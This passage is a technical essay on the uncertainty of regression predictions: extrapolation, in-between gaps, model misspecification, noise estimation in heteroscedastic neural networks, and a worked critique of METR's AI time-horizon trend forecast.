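The data may have little to do with how fast the error bars widen. For example, we can add one ReLU term, v · max(0, x − 3), to the Bayesian straight line, with a standard normal prior on v. The new term is zero at all five observed inputs, so the posterior for v is the same as its prior, and the intercept and slope keep their old posteriors. Predictions up to x = 3 don't change, but at x = 10 the new term adds 7² · 1 = 49 to the variance, which raises the parameter term from 0.41 to 49.4. Both models give the same probability to the five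 observations, so those observations can't favor either model.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies networks that classify inputs, where confidence depends on the ratio of the mean output to its standard deviation. For a Bayesian ReLU network with a Gaussian posterior over its weights, the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to the input's distance from the data. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the network can stay confident however far away the input is.

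Their remedy is to add infinitely many ReLU terms, with kinks at ever greater distances. In one dimension, the added variance is then proportional to x³ instead of x². The ratio falls to zero, and far from the data the classifier assigns equal probability to every class. The added terms have a mean of zero and negligible variance near the data, so one can add them to a trained network without changing its mean output. Whether the variance grows with the square or the cube of the distance depends on how many terms the analyst includes.

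### Gaps between clusters of data

A prediction can also be far from the data when it lies between observations. Suppose the experimenter takes ten readings, five at x = −3 and five at x = 3. With a flat prior, a straight line has a parameter term of 0.008 at each cluster and 0.004 halfway between them. The Gaussian process also has 0.008 at the clusters, but 1.00 in the middle. Observations on both sides determine the height in the middle well if the relationship is straight, but they barely constrain it if the relationship could be any smooth function with a length-scale of 1.

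Researchers call the larger variance in a gap between data points "in-between" uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network may have this uncertainty under the exact posterior over its weights, but that posterior is too complicated to calculate, and approximating it may lose the uncertainty. Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, replaces the posterior with a distribution in which all the weights are independent.

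Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the mean-field approximation on two clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. Its error bars were about as narrow in the gap between the clusters as they were near the data. With the same network and prior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that can come close to the exact posterior, gave wider error bars in the gap. The overconfidence therefore came from the approximation.

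The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose input weights are fixed. If the output weights wᵢ are independent, the variance of the output is

Var(f(x)) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

where hᵢ(x) is the output of the ith hidden unit and b is a constant. Each hᵢ(x)² is zero up to the kink and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function that is low at two points cannot rise between them. To vary in the gap and still pass through both clusters, the functions need weights that compensate for one another. An approximation with independent weights rules this out.

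Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend the argument to networks whose input weights are also uncertain. Along certain lines through the input space, the variance between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. They prove a similar limit for Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units. They also note that exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex variance, so a convex variance alone isn't evidence of a bad approximation.

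Adding layers removes the limit in theory. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired, but in their experiments training did not reliably find such solutions. *Liberty or Depth* (2020), by contrast, reports that deeper mean-field networks do show in-between uncertainty, though not as fully as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

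Standard tests can miss this failure because few randomly chosen test cases fall in a gap. In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues sorted real data sets by one input at a time, removed the middle third and tested on it. On three data sets, even a single best-fit network did about as well as Bayesian methods. On two others, covering building energy use and ship propulsion, both the single network and mean-field inference failed catastrophically. A third method, which treats the network as linear in its weights near the best fit and applies the formula for Bayesian linear regression, avoided these failures.

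### Comparisons at the edge of the data

Cho and colleagues compared three methods on a randomly drawn function. They fitted each to data between x = −3 and x = 1, then extended the fit to x = 3.

- A quadratic fitted by least squares had a confidence band that widened beyond the data, but the true curve still fell outside it.
- Kernel regularized least squares fits a sum of bumps centered on the observations. Its curve returned to the average outcome and its band collapsed, as in the five-bump model.
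- A Gaussian process produced nearly the same curve as the kernel method within the data, but its band widened beyond them and contained the true curve throughout.

This was a single function, so Cho and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of a medical or social experiment. They gave treated and untreated subjects different ranges of x, so estimating the treatment's effect required extrapolation for one group or the other. A linear model's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect too rarely at every x. The intervals from Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, contained it too rarely where the groups did not overlap. The Gaussian process's intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time where the groups overlapped, and more than 95 percent of the time elsewhere.

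The Gaussian process had an advantage in this test because Cho and colleagues built the true functions from bumps of the same shape as its kernel. But its intervals were still wider than necessary outside the region of overlap. They suggest this may be desirable because it is cautious, but intervals that cover more than their nominal rate are also miscalibrated.

An ordinary regression tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average training outcome in each. The prediction can't exceed the largest observed outcome, however far the new input is from the data. A Bayesian version may spread probability over several leaves for the same input, but the resulting variance is also bounded. For the five points, every leaf average lies between 0.2 and 2.0, so the standard deviation of the means can't exceed 0.9.

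*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree. The trees are oblique, meaning that each split uses a weighted combination of inputs instead of a single one. The prediction for a new input is approximately the leaf average if the input is close to the leaf's training data, and approximately the Gaussian process's prediction if it is further away.

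Andonovikj and colleagues tested trees with Gaussian processes on the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, with all training inputs between 0 and 1. The function never exceeds 6 in that range, but it is at least 7.8 for test inputs between 1.3 and 2, so an ordinary tree must be wrong by about 1.8 or more on every test case. The trees with Gaussian processes had much smaller errors there and about the same errors as ordinary trees inside the training range. Their average reported uncertainty also rose with distance from the data. But the researchers did not measure how often the intervals contained the outcome, so the experiment doesn't establish that the uncertainty rose by the right amount. They also warn that the direction and size of the extrapolation depend on the prior and the learned kernel settings.

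### Why a wide band can still be wrong

A 95 percent interval is calibrated if it contains 95 percent of the outcomes. All three models in the table are calibrated under their own assumptions. For example, if functions were drawn from the Gaussian process prior, the Gaussian process's interval at x = 10 would contain 95 percent of new observations on average across those functions. But there is only one true function, and the five points don't determine how it continues.

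Suppose the function continues as the straight line 1.0 + 0.46x. New observations at x = 10 then scatter around 5.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The straight-line model's interval, 4.26 to 6.88, contains practically all of them, while the Gaussian process's interval contains practically none, even though it is about one and a half times as wide. If the function instead falls back to zero beyond the data, as the response to a brief pulse might, the straight-line model's interval contains none of the new observations, the Gaussian process's interval contains practically all of them, and the five-bump model's narrow interval contains exactly 95 percent.

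The observations do provide some evidence for the straight line. Averaged over the priors, the probability density of the five outcomes is about ten times higher under the straight line than under the Gaussian process. However, this only compares how well the models predict outcomes where x is between −2 and 2. Using it to choose between their predictions at x = 10 assumes that the relationship keeps the same form that far out, which is the assumption in question.

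Cho and colleagues give an example in which the choice of prior changes the conclusion. In June 2008 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on handguns in Washington, D.C. To see whether the ruling affected sales elsewhere, Cho and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to monthly counts of handgun background checks in Vermont from before the ruling and extrapolated them to the following four years. With a kernel that allowed a linear trend, many of the later counts were higher than the model predicted. With one that allowed a quadratic trend, the error band was wide enough to include them. They conclude that the choice between the two trends is an assumption from outside the data.

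The experimenter with the five points could settle much of the disagreement by taking a reading at x = 10. If the reading were 5.6, the straight-line model would then predict 5.6 there and the Gaussian process 5.4, each with a parameter term just below 0.04. The five-bump model would still predict zero, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.39, because none of its bumps reaches that far.

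## When the form of the model is wrong

The posterior for the five points is a probability distribution over straight lines, so it doesn't represent any uncertainty about whether the relationship is straight. A more explicit notation for the posterior is p(w | D, M), where M is the model, meaning the shape of the curve, the noise distribution and the prior. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the outcomes. Haußmann and colleagues point out that only a change to the model can reduce the resulting error.

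### A line or a quadratic

Adding an x² term to the least-squares fit gives the curve 0.94 + 0.46x + 0.029x². At the five observed inputs, this curve differs from the line by at most 0.06.

| | line | quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.144 | 0.133 |
| prediction at x = 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| standard error of prediction at x = 0 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| prediction at x = 10 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| standard error of prediction at x = 10 | 0.73 | 6.8 |
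| 95 percent interval at x = 10 | 3.3 to 7.9 | −21 to 38 |

The coefficient of x² is 0.029, with a standard error of 0.069. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.27 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with a straight line and with a strong curve in either direction. A t test of whether the true coefficient is zero gives a p-value of 0.72, and many analysts would therefore drop the term and report the line. Dropping the term treats the coefficient as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

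The variance of the quadratic's prediction at x = 10 is 697.2 times the noise variance. The noise itself contributes 1, uncertainty in the intercept and slope contributes 10.2, and uncertainty in the curvature contributes 686. An analyst who reports the line leaves out the 686, and the line's interval does not show that it is missing.

We can't safely settle on the quadratic either. A cubic predicts −7.7 at x = 10, with a standard error of 92, and we can't choose between these curves using the five points.

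### More data, same error

Suppose the fitted quadratic is the true curve, the noise standard deviation is 0.2, and the experimenter fits a straight line to larger and larger samples at the same five inputs. Her estimates converge to the line with the smallest average squared distance from the true curve at those inputs. That line is 1.0 + 0.46x, which is 2.8 below the true curve at x = 10.

| observations | standard error of the line's height at x = 10 | average error there | true curvature, in standard errors |
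|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.064 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.0064 | 2.8 | 53 |

The posterior narrows in the same way around the same wrong line. With 50,000 observations, the 95 percent interval for a new reading at x = 10 runs from 5.2 to 6.0, but actual readings scatter around 8.4.

The last column compares the true coefficient of x² with the standard error she would get if she added that term. With 500 observations she would easily find the curve if she plotted the residuals or fitted a larger model. She has to look for it because a straight line has no parameter that could represent it.

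The closest line also depends on where the observations are. If a second laboratory measured the same curve at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimates would converge to 0.89 + 0.57x, which gives 6.6 at x = 10. With unlimited data, the two laboratories would report slopes of 0.46 and 0.57, each with a negligible standard error, and neither would have made a calculation error.

### Robust standard errors

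A common response to doubts about a model is to use robust standard errors, which go back to work by Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1980. The usual formula assumes that observations scatter around the line with the same variance at every x. The robust version uses each observation's own squared residual, eᵢ², instead. In the notation of the Bayesian calculation, the covariance of the estimated coefficients is

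(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · ( Σ eᵢ² φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ ) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator because the middle factor sits between two copies of the same matrix. In large samples of independent observations, it gives a valid standard error for the slope of the closest line, even if the relationship is curved or the noise changes with x.

The robust standard error is unreliable in small samples. For the five points, the slope's robust standard error is 0.041, lower than the usual standard error of 0.069, because residuals from a fitted line are smaller than the noise. A widely used small-sample correction doubles the robust figure to 0.083.

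The robust standard error also measures only how well the data determine the closest line, not how far that line is from the truth. It shrinks with more data, as the usual standard error does, but the error of 2.8 at x = 10 does not. The statistician David Freedman raised this objection in 2006, arguing that the usual standard errors are nearly right when the model is nearly right, and that a correct standard error for a meaningless parameter is of little use when the model is badly wrong.

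### Regression with almost no noise

The problem is clearest when the data contain almost no noise. Physicists can calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics, but each calculation takes a lot of computing time, so they fit a faster formula, called a surrogate model, to many such results. Repeating a calculation gives nearly the same energy, so the noise variance is close to zero. The parameter uncertainty is also close to zero because there are far more results than coefficients. Yet no choice of coefficients reproduces every result.

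If the five outcomes came from a simulation accurate to 0.001, the straight line's predictive standard deviation at x = 10 would be about 0.003, even though the line misses one of its training points by 0.24.

*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) analyzes this case. If a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation ε misses an outcome by a distance d, its negative log density contains the term d²/(2ε²), so the expected loss of the ordinary posterior grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. Swinburne and Perez show that a distribution over parameters avoids this only if, for every training point, it gives some probability to parameter values that reproduce that point exactly.

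To build such a distribution, they take each training point in turn and find the best-fitting curve among those that pass exactly through it. For a linear model, this needs only a small correction to the least-squares fit. The observation at x = −1, for example, gives the line 0.84 + 0.54x. The five points give lines with slopes from 0.41 to 0.54. One can then sample parameters from this collection, or from a box that encloses it. Unlike the width of the ordinary posterior, the spread does not go to zero as the data set grows.

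In one test, Swinburne and Perez fitted a quadratic to 100 noiseless points from a sine wave. The actual errors were often larger than three standard deviations of the ordinary Bayesian prediction, but their method's bounds contained them. They also fitted a formula with 1,596 coefficients to quantum calculations for tungsten. Between 0.2 and 2 percent of new results fell outside the bounds, and fewer did so with more training data. The method's predicted average error was only 23 percent above the actual one, so the bounds did not contain the results simply by being very wide.

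However, the new tungsten results came from the same collection as the training data. For the five points, the five lines predict values between 4.96 and 6.24 at x = 10, a range that still excludes the quadratic's value of 8.4. The method measures how badly a model fits where there are data, and the misfit can be much larger elsewhere.

### Misfit counted as noise

If the analyst estimates the noise variance instead of knowing it, the misfit goes into the estimate. Let m(x) be the distance between the true curve and the closest line. For a least-squares line,

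E[RSS] = (N − 2)σ² + Σ m(xᵢ)²

In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate therefore approaches σ² plus the average squared misfit, which is too large. Overfitting makes the estimate too small, so in a small sample the two errors can partly cancel.

If the fitted quadratic is the true curve, the misfit raises the estimate only from 0.040 to 0.042, because the curve is nearly straight between −2 and 2. Stronger curvature raises it much more. If the outcomes are exactly x², with no noise, the closest line is flat at 2 and the estimate RSS/(N − 2) is 4.7, so the analyst would report a noise standard deviation of 2.2.

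Repeated measurements can separate noise from misfit. In the earlier example of 500 observations, all 100 readings at each input were identical. If we take these readings at face value, the instrument has almost no noise, and the residuals arise because the true curve is not straight. But the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise under a straight-line model is still 0.0288.

Neural networks can represent almost any curve, but a trained network may still fit badly. In *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) derived the same sum of noise and squared misfit for networks with a fitted noise variance. They tested this result with a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble of five networks, using 1,000 points from the function x(1 + sin x) with noise of known variance.

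| true noise variance | estimate, Bayesian network | estimate, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 2.53 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 2.60 |
| 8.0 | 10.35 | 10.54 |

The estimated variance exceeded the true variance by about 2 at every noise level, as expected if the misfit adds to the noise. When the true variance was 0.5, the estimate was about five times as large.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates a separate noise value for every observation, with the values constrained to average zero. The correction lowered the Bayesian network's estimate from 2.41 to 1.12, still more than twice the true value. In their derivation for constant noise, it removes only the part of the misfit that is the same at every x. The misfit of a least-squares line with an intercept has no such part, so by that formula the correction would not help there.

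### A network that smooths over the signal

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show what misfit does to both kinds of uncertainty. They generated data from

y = sin( 1 / (5(x + 0.16)³) ) + ε

with x between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of x². To the left of x = 0.4 there is very little noise, but the function completes more than seven oscillations. To the right it is smooth and the noise is large. Correct estimates would therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

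They trained an ensemble of networks, each of which predicted a mean and a noise variance at every x. On the left, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations in nearly the same way, so their predictions agreed and the epistemic estimate was low. The distance between the data and the smoothed curve was counted as noise, which made the noise estimate far too high. The function on the left can be learned almost exactly, but an engineer using these estimates would conclude that the region is inherently unpredictable and that more measurements there wouldn't help.

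Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50, 100 and 500 training points. The epistemic estimate fell as the data set grew, but the misfit on the left remained. Averaged over the test inputs, the ensemble's bias fell from 0.147 with 100 points to 0.100 with 500, while its epistemic variance fell from 0.007 to 0.004 (standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.06).

A network of this size should be flexible enough to represent the oscillations. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the misfit to limited data and to regularization, which keeps a network from following every fluctuation in its training data. More data and longer training could therefore fix the misfit in principle, though they couldn't fix that of a straight line fitted to a curve. Their experiment stops at 500 points, so it doesn't show how much data the network would need.

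They advise checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. But some of their own estimates are too high to be lower bounds. With 100 points, two of the Bayesian approximations gave average epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far above any plausible error for a function that stays between −1 and 1.

### Averaging over several models

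An analyst who is unsure about the form of the model can give each candidate a probability and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) = Σₖ p(Mₖ | D) · p(y | x, D, Mₖ)

Each model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the density of the observed data averaged over the model's prior over its parameters. The law of total variance applies to models as it does to parameters, so differences between the models' predicted means add to the predictive variance.

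We can compare two models of the five points, the Bayesian straight line and the same line with an extra term c(x² − 2). Each model has prior probability one half and a known noise variance of 0.04. Subtracting 2 makes the new term average zero over the observed inputs, so the posteriors for the intercept and slope stay the same. The prior on c is normal with mean zero, and the table uses three different standard deviations for it.

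| prior standard deviation of c | probability of the quadratic | mean at x = 10 | predictive standard deviation at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| line only | – | 5.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 6.33 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 5.74 | 1.57 |

Averaging widens the prediction in every case, but by very different amounts. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01, the quadratic is as probable as the line but is nearly straight. With a standard deviation of 1, most of the prior probability is on strong curves that would fit the five points badly, so the quadratic has a low marginal likelihood and gets little weight. The prior with the intermediate standard deviation gives the widest prediction.

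The experimenter could also always include the x² term instead of averaging over models. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on its coefficient, the predictive standard deviation at x = 10 is 4.7. A richer prior then replaces the list of models, and Gaussian processes extend this idea by allowing any smooth function. She still has to specify how quickly the slope can change, and she can learn little about that from the five points. But giving a range for the curvature is at least more honest than setting it to zero without comment.

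Averaging covers only the models on the list. This list omits the cubic, so the cubic adds nothing to the variance. As the data grow, the probabilities usually concentrate on the listed model closest to the truth. This is desirable if the list contains the right model, but otherwise the probabilities concentrate on a wrong model, just as the posterior for a single line concentrates on a wrong line.

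### Held-out data from outside the range

Held-out observations from the training range can reveal misfit there, such as the ensemble's smoothed oscillations, but they provide little evidence about the fit at x = 10.

Holding out the edge of the data imitates extrapolation better. If we fit the line and the quadratic to the four observations from x = −2 to x = 1, both predict 1.80 for the fifth, where the observed value is 2.0. The predictions agree because the quadratic's coefficient for x² happens to be exactly zero on these four points. The held-out point is too close to the training data, and too noisy, to distinguish the two curves.

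New readings further out would be more informative. At x = 4 the original line and quadratic differ by 0.4, twice the noise standard deviation. Often nobody can take such a reading, because the new input is a structure larger than any yet built or a date in the future. If it is a date, people can take the reading once that date arrives.

### A forecast about AI, one year later

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the time that skilled people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated this horizon for leading models released since 2019, mostly on software tasks. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

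log(horizon) = α + β · (release date)

A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 212 days. The 95 percent interval, from 171 to 249 days, came from a bootstrap over tasks and runs. Extending the line, they forecast with 80 percent confidence that AI would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The interval is conditional on a straight line being the right form for the trend. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they call the main sources of their uncertainty. They also noticed that growth in 2024 and early 2025 looked faster, but they had only six models from that period.

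The table extends the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the paper, which came out in February 2025 and had a horizon of 59 minutes. Starting there favors the forecast, because that model was already above the fitted line. The measurement for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the two later ones come from a secondary source, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

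| model, and when METR added it | doubling every 212 days | doubling every 171 days | measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 2.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 4.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | at least 16 hours |

Measurement error could explain the first gap, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, but the later gaps are harder to explain that way. By May 2026 the measured horizon was about four times what the central trend implied, and nearly three times what the fast end of the interval implied. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving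 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The estimated slope is still accurate as an average. With a larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, well inside the original interval. For models released since 2023 it was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days. As with the two laboratories measuring one curve, the slope depends on which part of the record one fits. Some of the drop to 131 days comes from the new tasks, since the old ones gave 165 days for the same period.

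Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain the miss. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for these errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The analysis did not test for one possible bias, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

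METR also assumes a second straight line when it estimates each horizon, in which a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this line with a flexible curve and predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so difficulty for AI rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

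METR chose the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, partly because small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. The quadratic had the same problem at x = 10. This instability is a good reason not to publish a curve's prediction, but it is not evidence that growth will stay exponential.

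The forecast date for one-month tasks has not arrived. Metavert extrapolates the recent rate and gets mid-2027, more than a year before the 80 percent interval begins. Kwa and colleagues had made a similar calculation using only the 2024–2025 models, and it put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

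## Networks that predict their own noise level

So far, every model of the five points has assumed the same noise variance at every x. Real noise often changes with the input, for example when an instrument is less precise at high readings. A neural network can estimate this heteroscedastic noise if it has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Nix and Weigend described such a network in the mid-1990s in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, and it is still the usual starting point.

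### Two outputs and one loss

The training data contain an outcome for every input but no noise variance, so the second output has no target of its own. Maximum likelihood supplies one. Training minimizes the sum over all observations of

½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

This is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density, apart from a constant. The first term penalizes large variances, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. Training adjusts the weights using the gradients of this loss with respect to the two outputs:

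for the mean: −(y − μ) / σ²

for the variance: (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The gradient for the predicted variance σ² is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so the squared errors act as targets for σ². A single squared error is a very rough estimate of the variance, so the network has to combine errors from neighboring inputs to get a better one.

The gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. An observation 1 unit above the predicted mean gives a gradient of 25 if the predicted variance is 0.04, but only 0.25 if it is 4. A large predicted variance therefore reduces the effect of the error at that point on the mean.

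This weighting makes the estimates more precise if the predicted variances are right. Suppose the noise in the five-point experiment had a standard deviation of 1 at x = −2 and x = 2, and 0.1 at the other three inputs. Ordinary least squares would estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.28. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its noise variance would reduce that to 0.07.

Nix and Weigend found a smaller gain on 1,000 simulated points with known, varying noise. Predicting the variance instead of holding it constant reduced the mean squared error on new data from 0.593 to 0.570, as a fraction of the outcomes' variance. The true function's error was 0.563. About 67 percent of new errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 95 percent within two, almost exactly as expected for Gaussian noise. *Halo* (2026) reports that estimating the noise level also improves time-series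 forecasts, including point forecasts.

### Why the variance output leaves out epistemic uncertainty

*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) points out that the expected loss is lowest when the network's two outputs equal the true mean and the true noise variance. Even perfect training would therefore produce only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The predicted variance σ²(x) is easy to mistake for the full uncertainty because it changes with the input and comes with every prediction.

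With limited data, σ²(x) is a plug-in estimate. Like σ²_ML for the straight line, it would not change if every observation were repeated 100 times. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* notes that an earlier method for estimating the mean and variance assumes a large enough data set. With enough data, uncertainty about the mean is negligible wherever there are observations.

In practice, the predicted noise level also includes error from the model's misfit, as Nix and Weigend recognized. Some researchers still label all of it aleatoric. According to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), one group did so while listing the model's inability to fit among the possible causes. The label is misleading for the part due to misfit, because a better model would reduce it.

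### Hard regions counted as noise

If the variance output could take any value at each point, it would settle at the squared error, and the loss at that point would become

ln |y − μ| + ½

Halving an error then lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.01 to 0.005. Under a squared-error loss, the first improvement reduces the loss 10,000 times as much as the second.

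Nix and Weigend warned that early in training, some errors are large only because the network has not yet learned the mean at those points. The loss discounts these points as if they were noisy, so the network learns little more from them. To avoid this, they trained in three phases. They first trained the mean on half of the data with a constant variance, then froze the mean and trained the variance on the other half. Finally, they trained both outputs together on a new split of the data.

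Many later researchers trained both outputs together from the start. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can fail on an easy problem, a sine wave of height 0.4 with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates with a squared-error loss, but still missed part of the wave after 10 million updates with the likelihood loss.

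The network first fitted roughly the best straight line and predicted a variance that matched the large residuals. It then began to follow the wave on one side, where the predicted variance shrank and the observations gained weight. Observations in the badly fitted region eventually had about a hundredth of the weight that equal weighting would give them.

β-NLL, the remedy from Seitzer and colleagues, multiplies the loss at each point by σ²(x) raised to the power β. Training treats this factor as a constant, so it changes only each observation's weight. The gradient with respect to the predicted mean becomes the error divided by σ^(2−2β). The table compares two observations whose predicted variances equal their squared errors.

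| pull on the mean | error 0.1, variance 0.01 | error 1, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, the ordinary loss | 10 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β = 1, the same as squared error | 0.1 | 1 |

With β = 0.5 or 1, the networks fitted the sine wave without difficulty. On other tasks, the typical error of the mean output (root mean squared error on test data) was as follows:

| task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | squared error only |
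|---|---|---|---|
| energy needs of buildings | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| resistance of yachts | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| movement of a sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| movement of an object handled by a robot arm | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |
| distance in photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.378 |

In the sliding-object task, the points that the ordinary loss had discounted mattered most because they recorded physical interactions. β-weighting improved the mean on that task and most others, but not for the yachts. Its effect on the whole predictive distribution was less consistent. The average test log-likelihood rose from 18.7 to 24.7 for the robot arm but fell from −4.5 to −7.5 for the photographs. A network with a Student t distribution instead of a Gaussian reached 30.4 for the robot arm, but its mean was less accurate. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point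 and say that no single loss suits every task.

A better prediction of the mean doesn't guarantee an accurate noise estimate. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, trained groups of ten networks with β = 0.5 on simulated data with known noise. The predicted noise rose with the true noise, but matched it to within the spread of the predictions in only 7 of 12 experiments.

More recent studies disagree about how common the muted-gradient problem is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained large networks on molecular data, photographs of faces and tabular data. When they stopped training at the point where the predicted mean was most accurate on held-out data, the ordinary loss gave a mean about as accurate as β-weighting or a constant variance did. They suspect that earlier researchers saw the problem because those researchers stopped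 training when the likelihood was highest, before the mean had converged.

That can't explain the network's poor fit to the sine wave, which persisted after 10 million updates. Network size may matter more, since Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better with the ordinary loss.

The amount of data may matter too. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10 to 2,000 examples and repeated each experiment 50 times. On a robot-arm data set, results for networks with a variance output varied most between runs at 500 examples, where a single run had only a 14 percent chance of scoring within 10 percent of the average. Two methods without a variance output became steadily more consistent as the data grew. β-weighting removed much of the irregularity, which suggests that the loss was partly responsible, although Zhan and colleagues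 say this doesn't establish the full mechanism.

### Variances that collapse to zero

β-weighting changes how much each observation counts during training, but the variance output still has the squared training error as its target. If the mean passes through an observation, that target is zero.

The five points show how this can ruin a fit. The line 1.2 + 0.46x passes exactly through the observation at x = 0 but is further from three of the other four points than the least-squares line is. Suppose the variance output is 0.1 at those four points, so that together they contribute −2.9 to the loss. The error at x = 0 is zero, so that point contributes only ½ ln σ². If its variance is 0.01, the total loss is −5.2, which is worse than the −6.4 of the least-squares line with its best constant variance. But with a variance of 10⁻⁶ the total is −9.8, and with 10⁻¹² it is −16.7. The loss can be lowered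 without limit whenever the variance function is flexible enough to drop towards zero at a single input.

Bishop and Qazaz prevented this by integrating over the coefficients of the mean curve. In their 1996 experiment, this raised the average test log-likelihood per point from −17.1 or worse to −1.38. Maximum likelihood and the Bayesian method used the same flexible functions for the mean and the variance, with the same penalty on large coefficients, so the improvement came from the integration. Integrating adds a term to the loss that grows as the observations determine the curve more tightly. When the variance at one point shrinks toward zero, the increase in this term cancels the decrease in ½ ln σ².

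Exact integration is impractical for a large network, so researchers have looked for other ways to prevent the collapse, such as penalizing complicated functions. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that for fully flexible mean and variance functions, the loss has no finite minimum unless both functions are penalized. In the paper's experiments, a weak penalty on the mean let it pass through nearly every observation, while a strong one flattened it so that the model treated almost everything as noise. The change between these extremes was often abrupt, leaving a fairly narrow range of useful settings.

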